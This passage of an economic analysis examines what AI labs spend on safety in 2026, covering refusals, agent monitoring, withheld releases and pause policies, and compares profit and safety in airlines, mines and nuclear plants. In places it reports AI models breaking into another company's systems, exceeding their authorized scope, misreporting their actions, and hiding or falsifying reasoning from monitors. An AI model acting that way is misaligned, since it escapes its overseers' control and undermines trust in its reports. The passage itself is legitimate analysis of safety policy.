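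Refusals also cost money, because almost all of the people refused asked for something harmless. The older system refused about 3,800 of every million requests, and the newer one refused about 500. If Anthropic lost only the average revenue from each refused request, these rates would have cost it $65 million and $8.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. The actual cost could be higher, since biologists and security researchers are more likely to be refused and might take all their work elsewhere.

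OpenAI has a more expensive safeguard for its own research. After its models broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, it introduced new monitoring for training and testing, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for the monitoring. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, it covers work in which models at the level of Sol or above use tools, and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

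The 20 percent applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, and it varies a lot between tasks. If that inference made up a quarter of a lab's computing, monitoring would add 5 percent to the total computing bill. Monitoring probably costs more than Anthropic's customer filters because the monitor has to follow a model's reasoning through a long series of actions.

Monitoring needs little human labor. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system, which reviews completed work, flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week and sent about 50 of them to people. A small team could read that many, so nearly all the cost is computing. Having people check even 1 percent of the flagged transcripts would mean reading about 1,000 a week, 20 times as many.

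### Testing, outside evaluation and compliance

Automated tests are cheap by a lab's standards. Running Claude Fable 5 through the whole Artificial Analysis index cost just under $10,000. That index measures ability, but tests for dangerous skills should need about as much computing if they are about as long. Human testers cost more. In early 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to defeat its classifiers and paid $55,000 in prizes. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, which would have cost $370,000 at $100 an hour.

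Governments and donors pay for much of the outside evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year from public funds, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has relied on donations instead of fees from the labs. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It will pay mainly for computing and staff time, and it will also give up some secrecy. Testing becomes expensive when a lab delays the release of a finished model until the results are in, because it loses sales in the meantime.

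No lab has published what it spends on complying with AI laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that its proposed AI rules would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these add 5 to 9 percent to the system's cost. Those figures describe products such as software for screening job applicants. A frontier lab's legal costs should not grow in proportion to the size of its training runs. If compliance cost Anthropic $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

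### A 5 percent increase at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and infrastructure. Suppose it had bought 5 percent more and used all of it for safety. The extra cost would have been

0.05 × $5.6 billion = $280 million

If safety research already took 6 percent of all computing, or $336 million, the increase would have nearly doubled that spending. It would have used up 29 percent of Anthropic's $974 million operating profit that quarter. It would also have equaled 2.4 percent of revenue and 0.2 percent of the $131 billion that, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had on hand.

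The business could have paid for the increase out of that quarter's profit, although shareholders would have noticed the lower earnings. Whether profit can cover such an increase changes from quarter to quarter.

| 2026 | 5% of computing ($ million) | Share of revenue | Operating result without it ($ million) | With it ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 170 | 3.6% | −1,670 | −1,840 |
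| Second quarter | 280 | 2.4% | 974 | 694 |
| Third quarter | 495 | 2.9% | −567 | −1,062 |

Anthropic had no operating profit in the first and third quarters to pay for any increase. The third-quarter loss included the non-cash donation charge, so a reader who looked only at the operating result would conclude that Anthropic could no longer afford an increase it could easily have paid for three months earlier.

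Costs are easier to compare across quarters or companies as a share of revenue than as a share of profit, because revenue fluctuates less. Using revenue also allows a comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes large losses and so has no profit to measure against. The share of revenue also roughly indicates the effect on customers. Anthropic could have recovered the $280 million by raising its prices by 2.4 percent, if customers had bought no less.

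Cash reserves show how long a lab could keep paying. The increase would cost $280 million a quarter, or $1.1 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's $131 billion in reserves. But Anthropic has promised much of that money to suppliers, and its computing bill is growing. Its contracts require payments of $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and adding 5 percent to that would cost $3.5 billion.

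Some proposals ask for far more. In the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) suggests that labs give safety a quarter of their computing once models reach a specified level of ability. ptd takes the 25 percent from nuclear power plants, where safety accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. That comparison is weak evidence of what AI research needs, but the figure can be used to estimate a cost. In the third quarter, 25 percent of Anthropic's computing was worth about $2.5 billion, or 15 percent of its revenue. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

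### Where the computing power comes from

A lab can also meet such targets without buying more chips, by moving some from other work. Its computing bill stays the same, but it gives up some of that work. Larsen and Dean (2026), a blog post, includes a second version of its invented example in which capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of computing. Other research and misuse filters each rise to 11 percent. Most of the remaining computing goes to serving customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent.

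Taking chips away from customers would be expensive for a lab with high margins. Anthropic brought in about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts. If the company was using all its chips, moving $280 million of computing from customers to safety would have cost it about $1.9 billion in sales. Taking the same amount from capability research would not have reduced sales that quarter, but it might have delayed the next model.

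In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) takes a regulator's point of view on whether computing for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting lost service and delays to new capabilities. Taking computing from customers reduces service now. Taking it from capability research delays the better service that finished models would provide, but gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. If the finished models would improve service enough, it is better to take computing from customers. Otherwise, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well.

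In Gan's baseline, taking computing power only from customers, and taking more of it early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on the assumed starting risk. If that risk is 25 percent, the customers-only policy lowers it to 14 percent.

A lab deciding for itself would calculate differently, because it would count the lost sales. Anthropic's margins suggest that it would rather buy more chips or take them from research than lose sales. If it took them from research, safety teams would be in a weak position, since they are part of research and compete with the people building the next product.

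### Safety work that pays for itself

All these estimates treat safety spending as a pure cost, but some of it brings in revenue. Businesses will pay more for an AI agent that doesn't delete their files or follow instructions hidden in a malicious web page. If higher sales had recovered 60 percent of the extra $280 million, the net cost would have been $112 million, or 11 percent of the quarter's operating profit. A company needs no financial slack for safety work that recovers its full cost, only enough cash to fund the work until the revenue arrives.

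This is a good reason to be skeptical when a lab says it can't afford safety work. But a lab that cares about profit will already be doing the safety work that pays for itself, so spending more would lower its profit. Suppose safety spending of x raises the invented lab's yearly gross profit by 4√x. The lab does best by spending 4, which raises gross profit by 8. Any further spending would add less to gross profit than it costs.

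| Safety spending | Added gross profit | Net gain | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 36 | 24 | −12 | 16 |

At a spending level of 16, safety work as a whole still pays for itself, but the lab has given up a profit of 4. In the table, raising spending from 4 to 9 more than doubles the safety budget but lowers profit by only 1, because the first projects beyond the most profitable level nearly pay for themselves. A lab therefore needs little financial slack for a modest increase and much more for a very large one.

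How quickly the returns on safety spending fall depends on who benefits. Customers notice when a model makes fewer mistakes, so reducing mistakes should keep paying off for some time. They get little from research into whether future models might deceive their developers, or from tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Such work may still protect a lab from lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation.

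Profitable safety work can also speed up AI development, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Gan finds that a lab loses little by committing compute to safety research before it knows how productive that research will be, unless the research also advances capability. The safety projects that are easiest to justify to shareholders may therefore do the least to slow a race.

Investors hear mostly about safety spending that is also profitable. Mowshowitz thinks that in its prospectus, Anthropic plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety in order to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the company may be willing to spend more on safety than the filing suggests, but shareholders who relied on the filing when they bought could object when a safety measure reduces profits.

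## Case evidence: delayed releases, withheld models and refused revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model in 2026 that they could have sold, and Anthropic refused a government customer's terms. Such decisions are better evidence of what a lab will give up than anything it tells investors. But they are hard to interpret, because a lab acting out of caution may also be short of chips, worried about its reputation or protecting later sales.

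### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. It cited a leap in the model's ability to hack. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. On June 9, after about two months, Anthropic gave ordinary customers a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

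Nobody knows what a general release would have earned. Suppose it would have added 10 percent to Anthropic's revenue for two months of the second quarter. That comes to about $770 million in sales, or $650 million after serving costs at an 85 percent margin. Anthropic's operating profit that quarter would have been two thirds higher than the $974 million it reported. But Anthropic had just lost $1.67 billion in a quarter when it made the decision, so it wasn't giving up part of an established profit.

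The decision may have cost Anthropic much less than $650 million because chips were scarce. Anthropic arranges long-term computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Capacity that arrived in April 2026 would date from orders placed between October 2024 and April 2025. Anthropic's revenue was about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and almost ten times that in the second quarter of 2026. Unless the company foresaw that growth, it would have had to serve Mythos Preview by taking chips away from paying customers or renting more at short notice. Some of the $650 million would then have replaced other sales.

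Anthropic could also gain from the announcement. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is telling customers and investors how good the model is. The selected organizations got to try it, and they are the kind of customers a lab wants.

The size of the company's lead matters more to the argument than either of these. If Anthropic was several months ahead of its rivals in hacking, it could wait two months and still be first to sell that capability. Being ahead of the trend doesn't guarantee being ahead of competitors, though, since they may also have unreleased models. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader slows down in proportion to its lead, regardless of how much money it has. This case fits that pattern at least as well as it fits an explanation based on profits.

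### Refused customers

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began earlier, in a quarter when the company was losing money. In a public statement in February 2026, Amodei explained the refusal, arguing that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. In addition to President Trump's order to federal agencies, the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can discourage other defense suppliers from using its models. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

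The direct loss was small. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, awarded in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million, or about 4 percent of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The indirect loss could be larger. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protections, but Nolan's account of the prospectus gives no dollar figure. If the dispute deterred customers worth 2 percent of revenue, Anthropic would have lost $340 million in the third quarter, more than the full value of the contract.

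OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within days, so some of the business probably went to a competitor. Anthropic had other reasons to accept that loss. Its researchers are expensive to replace, and some might have left if it had given in. Some customers may also trust a supplier more after it has turned down a powerful client. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, but it might have grown faster without the refusal.

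In the same statement, Amodei said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That was probably more than it gave up with the Pentagon contract, and its total revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion. Cutting off these companies also had a commercial benefit, because a Chinese developer with access to Claude can use Claude's answers to train a rival model.

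Much more money is at stake when Anthropic enforces its ordinary rules. Customers it had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to EconoTimes. If Anthropic had dropped all of them, it would have lost $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion in the third quarter, up to half of its adjusted operating profit. The company told investors that stricter enforcement may slow its growth, but did not say by how much or when. Some of these customers may have broken only a commercial term, so the figure doesn't measure dangerous use. It does give a rough idea of how much strict enforcement could cost, and a lab can enforce its rules loosely without announcing it.

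### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorized, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

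OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, not for lack of ability. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month it cancelled the successor. It had also released new versions of its cheaper Sol and Luna models a week before the cancellation, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

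Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra therefore probably cost OpenAI a modest amount. OpenAI took in about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter. If the model would have raised revenue by 5 percent for two months, canceling it cost about $330 million in sales, or 3 percent of the cash OpenAI uses in a quarter. The actual loss was smaller, because OpenAI saved the cost of serving those sales and could probably reuse some of the work in its next model.

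OpenAI could afford this despite an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter. A lab that is losing money but has plenty of funding from investors can cancel a release, at least when a replacement is a few weeks away.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Businesses give agents access to their files and accounts, and an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did could drive away more customers than it attracts. The company was already under scrutiny after its models broke into another company's systems in July, and it had postponed a share listing, citing public concern about safety. Cancelling may therefore have saved OpenAI more money than it lost. Even so, managers had to accept a definite loss of sales in October to avoid a possible loss later, and companies often fail to do that.

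Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit and notes that it had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. Those pauses could matter more than the canceled release, because they delay whatever OpenAI would have built next. Jackson objects, however, to a private company deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. This worry makes economic sense, because the next such model may arrive when OpenAI has no recent flagship to fall back on, and canceling it would then cost far more.

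### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Anthropic made a much more expensive promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, when it committed to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up with the dangers. The third version of the policy, adopted in February 2026, no longer commits it to pause regardless of what rivals do, and separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

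Anthropic kept part of its earlier promise. It said it would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This commits Anthropic to giving up some of its lead, but only while it believes it has one.

Anthropic was not short of money when it changed the policy, having raised $30 billion earlier that month. It also refused the Pentagon's terms that month. The same managers made both decisions with the same finances, so spare money can't explain why they kept one expensive rule and relaxed another. The rules' different effects on the race can, because refusing a customer doesn't slow a lab's work on its next model, whereas a pause gives rivals time to overtake it.

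By October the company was far richer, but it had not returned to its earlier position. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, it will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. If a company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, it has little use for a large cash reserve except to move faster.

OpenAI's leaders also prefer joint limits. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. It also quotes Anthropic's head of alignment, who wrote in September that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." Such statements don't commit either company to anything, and each can make them knowing that the other probably won't stop. But a sincere company would say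 the same things if it were in a race it couldn't leave on its own. Support for a binding agreement with real penalties would help distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones.

### Who can decide to earn less

Anthropic's founders have unusual freedom to accept lower profits. According to the company's prospectus, they hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote out the managers for testing a model too long. Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's shares carry any right to profits.

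Mowshowitz is less impressed by the trust. He points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks its members look better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. Employees also own shares, so the people who could overrule the trustees stand to gain financially from growth. The structure shields the founders' decisions from stock market pressure, but only the founders can decide to use that protection for restraint.

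Risk factors take up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages. Nolan found warnings among them that the company's models have become better at concealing their objectives and that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats all these harms only as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. This is partly because a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares. Still, managers who measure danger by its cost to the company will be much less cautious than outsiders would want.

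Investors showed little sign of discounting Anthropic's stock for its duty to balance profit against a public benefit when the company went public in November. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares sold for $83, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had expected, and closed at just over $97 on the first day, while US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that this duty could lead some investors to discount the stock, particularly if disputes like the one with the Pentagon drew attention to it.

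These investors had read about the Pentagon dispute and bought anyway, which suggests that the company's refusal of one customer didn't frighten them. They had not priced in a long pause, because the company had told them it would not pause alone.

### Models that stay inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI now hold models far stronger than the ones they sell. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the labs' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain. Some have hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written out a misleading version of it. Staff are divided over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones.

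Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Mills's two dozen sources are a small sample from companies with thousands of staff, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The employees were also predicting decisions that managers have yet to make. Their fears are still informative, because employees know what the models can do and can see how executives react to bad test results.

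An unreleased model brings in no revenue from customers, but it is still valuable to its owner. A research version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years. Such a model can also write code, run experiments and help train its successor. If it makes Anthropic's researchers 20 percent more productive, the gain would be worth almost $2 billion on half-year research spending of $9.7 billion. A lab could therefore keep its best model off the market for purely competitive reasons, especially when chips are scarce and researchers compete with customers for them.

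Withholding a model doesn't necessarily prevent harm either. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company may slow down "even when it costs us." As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to allow for more security.

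This delay is closer to a real sacrifice of speed than April's restricted release was, since it postpones both commercial and internal use of the model. It is also harder to check, because outsiders don't know when training would otherwise have begun.

### The cost of waiting a quarter

Anthropic's growth in the spring of 2026 allows a rough estimate of what a longer delay might cost. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. If a delay had prevented all of that growth, the company would have lost $6.8 billion in sales that quarter, or about 5 percent of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand in October.

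The estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because much of the growth came from models already on sale, and delaying the next one would not have stopped it. In other respects the estimate is far too optimistic.

Growth lost in one quarter also lowers sales in the quarters that follow. Let R₀ be revenue in the quarter before the delay and R₁, R₂ and so on the revenue that would have followed without it. If the delay moves the whole path back by one quarter, the company earns R₀ instead of R₁, then R₁ instead of R₂. Its total loss by quarter T is

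(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R_T − R_{T−1}) = R_T − R₀

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic would have lost about $12.2 billion ($17.0 billion minus $4.7 billion, allowing for rounding). The loss would keep growing for as long as revenue did, and would total about $25 billion if revenue reached $30 billion a quarter.

| Effect of a one-quarter delay | Lost sales by September 2026 ($ billion) | Share of $131 billion |
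|---|---|---|
| Growth lost in the second quarter only | 6.8 | 5% |
| Whole path moves back a quarter | 12.2 | 9% |
| Path moves back and a tenth of customers leave | 13.9 | 11% |

Computing bills don't fall along with sales. Anthropic's operating costs in the second quarter were $10.6 billion. If revenue had stayed at $4.7 billion and costs had not changed, its operating profit of almost $1 billion would have been a loss of $5.9 billion. It could have saved a little on serving customers, but only by cutting its chip rentals at short notice.

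The cost of losing a lead over competitors is the hardest to estimate, but Anthropic's third quarter gives a hint. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, points out that it was the first quarter in which the company added fewer dollars of revenue than in the one before. Mowshowitz thinks this was likely because Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's for a while, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in summer. If Anthropic had added another $6.8 billion, as in the spring, its revenue would have been $1.4 billion higher. If it had kept growing at 144 percent a quarter, its revenue would have been $11 billion higher. A company of that size can't be expected to sustain that rate, so the cost of a quarter spent slightly behind is probably near the lower figure. But Anthropic released several models during that quarter, and a lab that released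 nothing would fall further behind.

Investors could lose more than the company. At $97 a share, Anthropic was worth around $1.7 trillion, so a 1 percent fall in the share price would cost shareholders about $17 billion, two and a half times the lost sales in the simple estimate. The company would lose no cash directly. But it pays its staff partly in shares and may need to sell more shares to meet its computing contracts, so a large fall would make paying staff and funding those contracts more expensive.

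The same simple estimate gives a smaller number for OpenAI. Its revenue grew by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, so losing that growth would cost it slightly less than the cash it uses in a month, though it would have to cover the loss with investors' money.

These figures suggest that either lab could afford to delay a release by one quarter, and that Anthropic could afford two or three quarters if most of its customers waited. Customers would wait only if rivals had nothing much better to offer. A year's delay would be harder to afford, because rivals would probably release several generations of models in that time.

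### Did the richer lab hold back more?

The cases don't line up with profits in any simple way.

| Decision in 2026 | Operating result that quarter | Rough direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February | −$1.7 billion | Up to $0.2 billion |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause alone, February | −$1.7 billion | None |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | +$1.0 billion | $0 to $0.7 billion |
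| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | About $0.3 billion |

Anthropic, the more profitable lab, accounts for two of the three acts of restraint, but it would account for at least two half the time if each act were equally likely to come from either lab. OpenAI canceled a finished model and paused the development of others while it was losing more than a dollar for each dollar it took in. The costs in the last column rest on assumptions, but all of them are small compared with what either lab had raised from investors, so these decisions don't show how much a lab would give up if restraint required a large sacrifice.

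Older cases don't support the pattern either. Anthropic had almost no revenue when it finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022, yet it held the model back, partly because it didn't want to start a race. Google, which was enormously profitable, also kept its LaMDA chatbot from the public, and managers told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a startup did. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by the end of March 2023 both Anthropic and Google had chatbots on the market. Google was still about as rich as before, so it changed its mind because of a competitor.

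Even a clearer link between profit and restraint would be hard to interpret, because strong models cause both. A lab with the best model earns more and also has the most reason to withhold it. Anthropic worried about Mythos Preview because it was so capable, and the same technical progress helped produce the company's second-quarter profit. Profits and withheld models would therefore be correlated even if managers ignored profit when deciding what to release. Caution may also raise profit by attracting businesses that want a reliable supplier.

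Outsiders also see a biased selection of cases, because a lab has good reason to announce that it withheld a model but no reason to announce that it released a model of doubtful safety on schedule. Nobody publishes a list of the releases that executives approved over safety staff's objections, or of the models that labs decided not to train, so outsiders cannot count either.

A better test would follow one lab before and after it received money for a reason unrelated to its models or its attitude to safety. Anthropic's share sale doesn't qualify, because investors based the price they paid on the fast growth they expected.

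## Studies of other industries: do profitable firms spend more on safety?

Economists have come closer to such a test in other industries. Airlines, factories and mines have long records of accidents, and some of them gained or lost money for reasons unrelated to their attitude to safety. Most of this research measures accidents and injuries instead of spending because companies don't generally track what they spend on safety (Cohn and Wardlaw, *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, 2016).

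### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, so that the cost of a crash could not lower the profit that was supposed to explain it. If D is an airline's number of departures in thousands and M is its earlier margin, the model is

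expected accidents = D × exp(a + bM + other factors)

The other factors include the length of flights, the airline's experience and the year. Rose estimated b at −0.97. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, could expect about 7 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. In one version of the model, accident rates also fell by about 7 percent a year regardless of profits, so the higher margin corresponded to roughly one year of the industry's general progress.

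The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that just includes zero. But the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This counts against the explanation that some managers are simply good at both making money and avoiding crashes.

Most of the effect came from smaller airlines. For them, the same difference in margin went with 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. In reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, an extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. Rose suggests that large airlines may be less short of money, or that the federal regulator may watch them more closely.

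The main weakness is that nothing in the study changed an airline's profits independently of the rest of its business. A later study by Madsen also complicates the result. According to Brigham Young University, which announced the study, Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. This may be because managers who are just short of a target gain the most from small savings. A newly listed company such as Anthropic, which now reports to shareholders every quarter, could also be tempted to make such savings.

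### Cash and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records with the accounts of 2,251 US companies from 2002 to 2009. Following individual workplaces over time, they found that when a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the next year. That is a larger change than earlier researchers had found after safety inspections that ended in a fine. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but a given workplace did not become safer when its owner's cash increased.

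Debt often rises because a business is doing badly, and a struggling business could have more injuries for reasons other than debt, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three outside events that changed companies' cash. In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. In 2008, companies with loans falling due struggled to replace them. Throughout the period, swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers could spend on their other businesses.

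In all three cases, injuries fell when cash rose and rose when cash fell. Injuries changed by only about 2 to 4 percent, but the amounts of cash were also fairly small. Scaled up to a typical difference in cash flow between companies, the effect is 8.4 to 11.9 percent. The credit crisis is the weakest case because injuries at the two groups of companies were already moving differently before it began. The oil comparison depends on just 19 companies. But a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results, because mostly different companies gained or lost cash in each case.

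Pressure from lenders seems to have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety gets worse after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors push it to cut costs. Even a rich company can put that sort of pressure on its own managers. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. BP was not short of cash, but federal investigators blamed the explosion partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

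### Mines in a boom

A company usually has extra cash because its product is selling well, which is also when slowing down costs the most. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated these effects using three decades of data on US metal mines and the world prices of 16 metals. A mine has little influence on the world price of gold, so a rise in that price is close to a random windfall.

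When the price of the metal a mine produced rose by 10 percent, injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5 percent in the next quarter. Inspectors also found about 1.3 percent more safety violations, which suggests that managers were neglecting safety and that the extra injuries were not only due to tired or inexperienced workers.

Many of the mines belonged to companies that also mined other metals. If the price of silver rises, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine has more money to spend on both. But the price of gold hasn't changed, so stopping work at the gold mine for repairs costs no more than before. When the prices of the metals from a company's other mines rose by 10 percent, injuries at a mine fell by about 0.2 percent.

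Extra cash alone therefore made mines safer, but mines became more dangerous when the cash came with a reason to produce more. The sizes of the two effects aren't strictly comparable, because a parent company probably passes on only part of a sister mine's windfall. Another result also supports this conclusion, since a rise in the price of a mine's own output increased injuries about twice as much at mines in larger groups as at mines that stood alone. Charles and colleagues expected this difference because a mine that can already get money from its parent has less use for the extra cash and just as much reason to produce more.

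### Nuclear plants and the cost of a shutdown

Higher profits can also make a firm more careful if an accident would stop it from earning them. When US states deregulated electricity around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that charged market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. Fires, unplanned power changes and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the reactors that were sold, even though they were producing more electricity and critics had expected the new owners to cut corners on safety. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

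Hausman thinks the reason is that reactors are cheap to run, so an owner selling power at market prices loses a lot of profit whenever one is shut down. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day above its running costs. A repair that cuts the chance of a 30-day shutdown by 10 percentage points is then worth $3 million to the owner. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers lost less from a shutdown.

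The same reasoning could apply to an AI lab. A high gross margin makes both voluntary and forced delays expensive, so a lab that expected regulators or customers to punish an accident would have more reason to prevent it. In Hausman's account, this incentive depends heavily on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. She also warns that an owner might skip repairs at a plant that is about to close, and that nobody can directly measure the most important risk, a catastrophic accident.

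### Profits and responsibility ratings

A much larger body of research covers whether profitable companies behave more responsibly in general. Many of these studies use ratings from KLD, a research firm that scored large US companies on how they treated employees, customers, communities and the environment. Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, found that among 469 large companies, those with higher profits in 1989 had better ratings in 1990. The link was strong for profit relative to assets but weak for profit relative to shareholders' equity.

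Waddock and Graves took this as support for the idea that companies spend some of their spare resources on good conduct. But companies with better ratings in 1990 also tended to earn more in 1991. They suggest a virtuous circle, in which profit pays for good conduct and good conduct raises profit. A one-year lag can't establish this. Well-run companies tend to stay profitable and well rated from year to year, so both correlations could appear even if neither profit nor conduct affected the other.

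Later studies with more data have produced conflicting results. *Slack-resources hypothesis* followed 624 US companies from 2001 to 2007 and found that better financial performance came before better social performance, with the money going to particular areas such as product issues. However, it measured financial performance by companies' stock market value, which reflects investors' hopes as well as money in hand. In *Revisiting the corporate social performance-financial performance link*, Zhao and Murrell repeated the 1997 study with a larger sample and a longer period, and concluded that its findings might not hold for other samples. *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance* (2024) describes dozens of studies on the subject, some of which found a positive relationship, some a negative one and some none.

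Chiu and Sharfman offer a reason for the confusion. In their sample of 124 large companies, visibility to outsiders influenced social performance more than profit did, so profitable companies that drew little outside attention had little reason to do more.

### Competition and responsibility ratings

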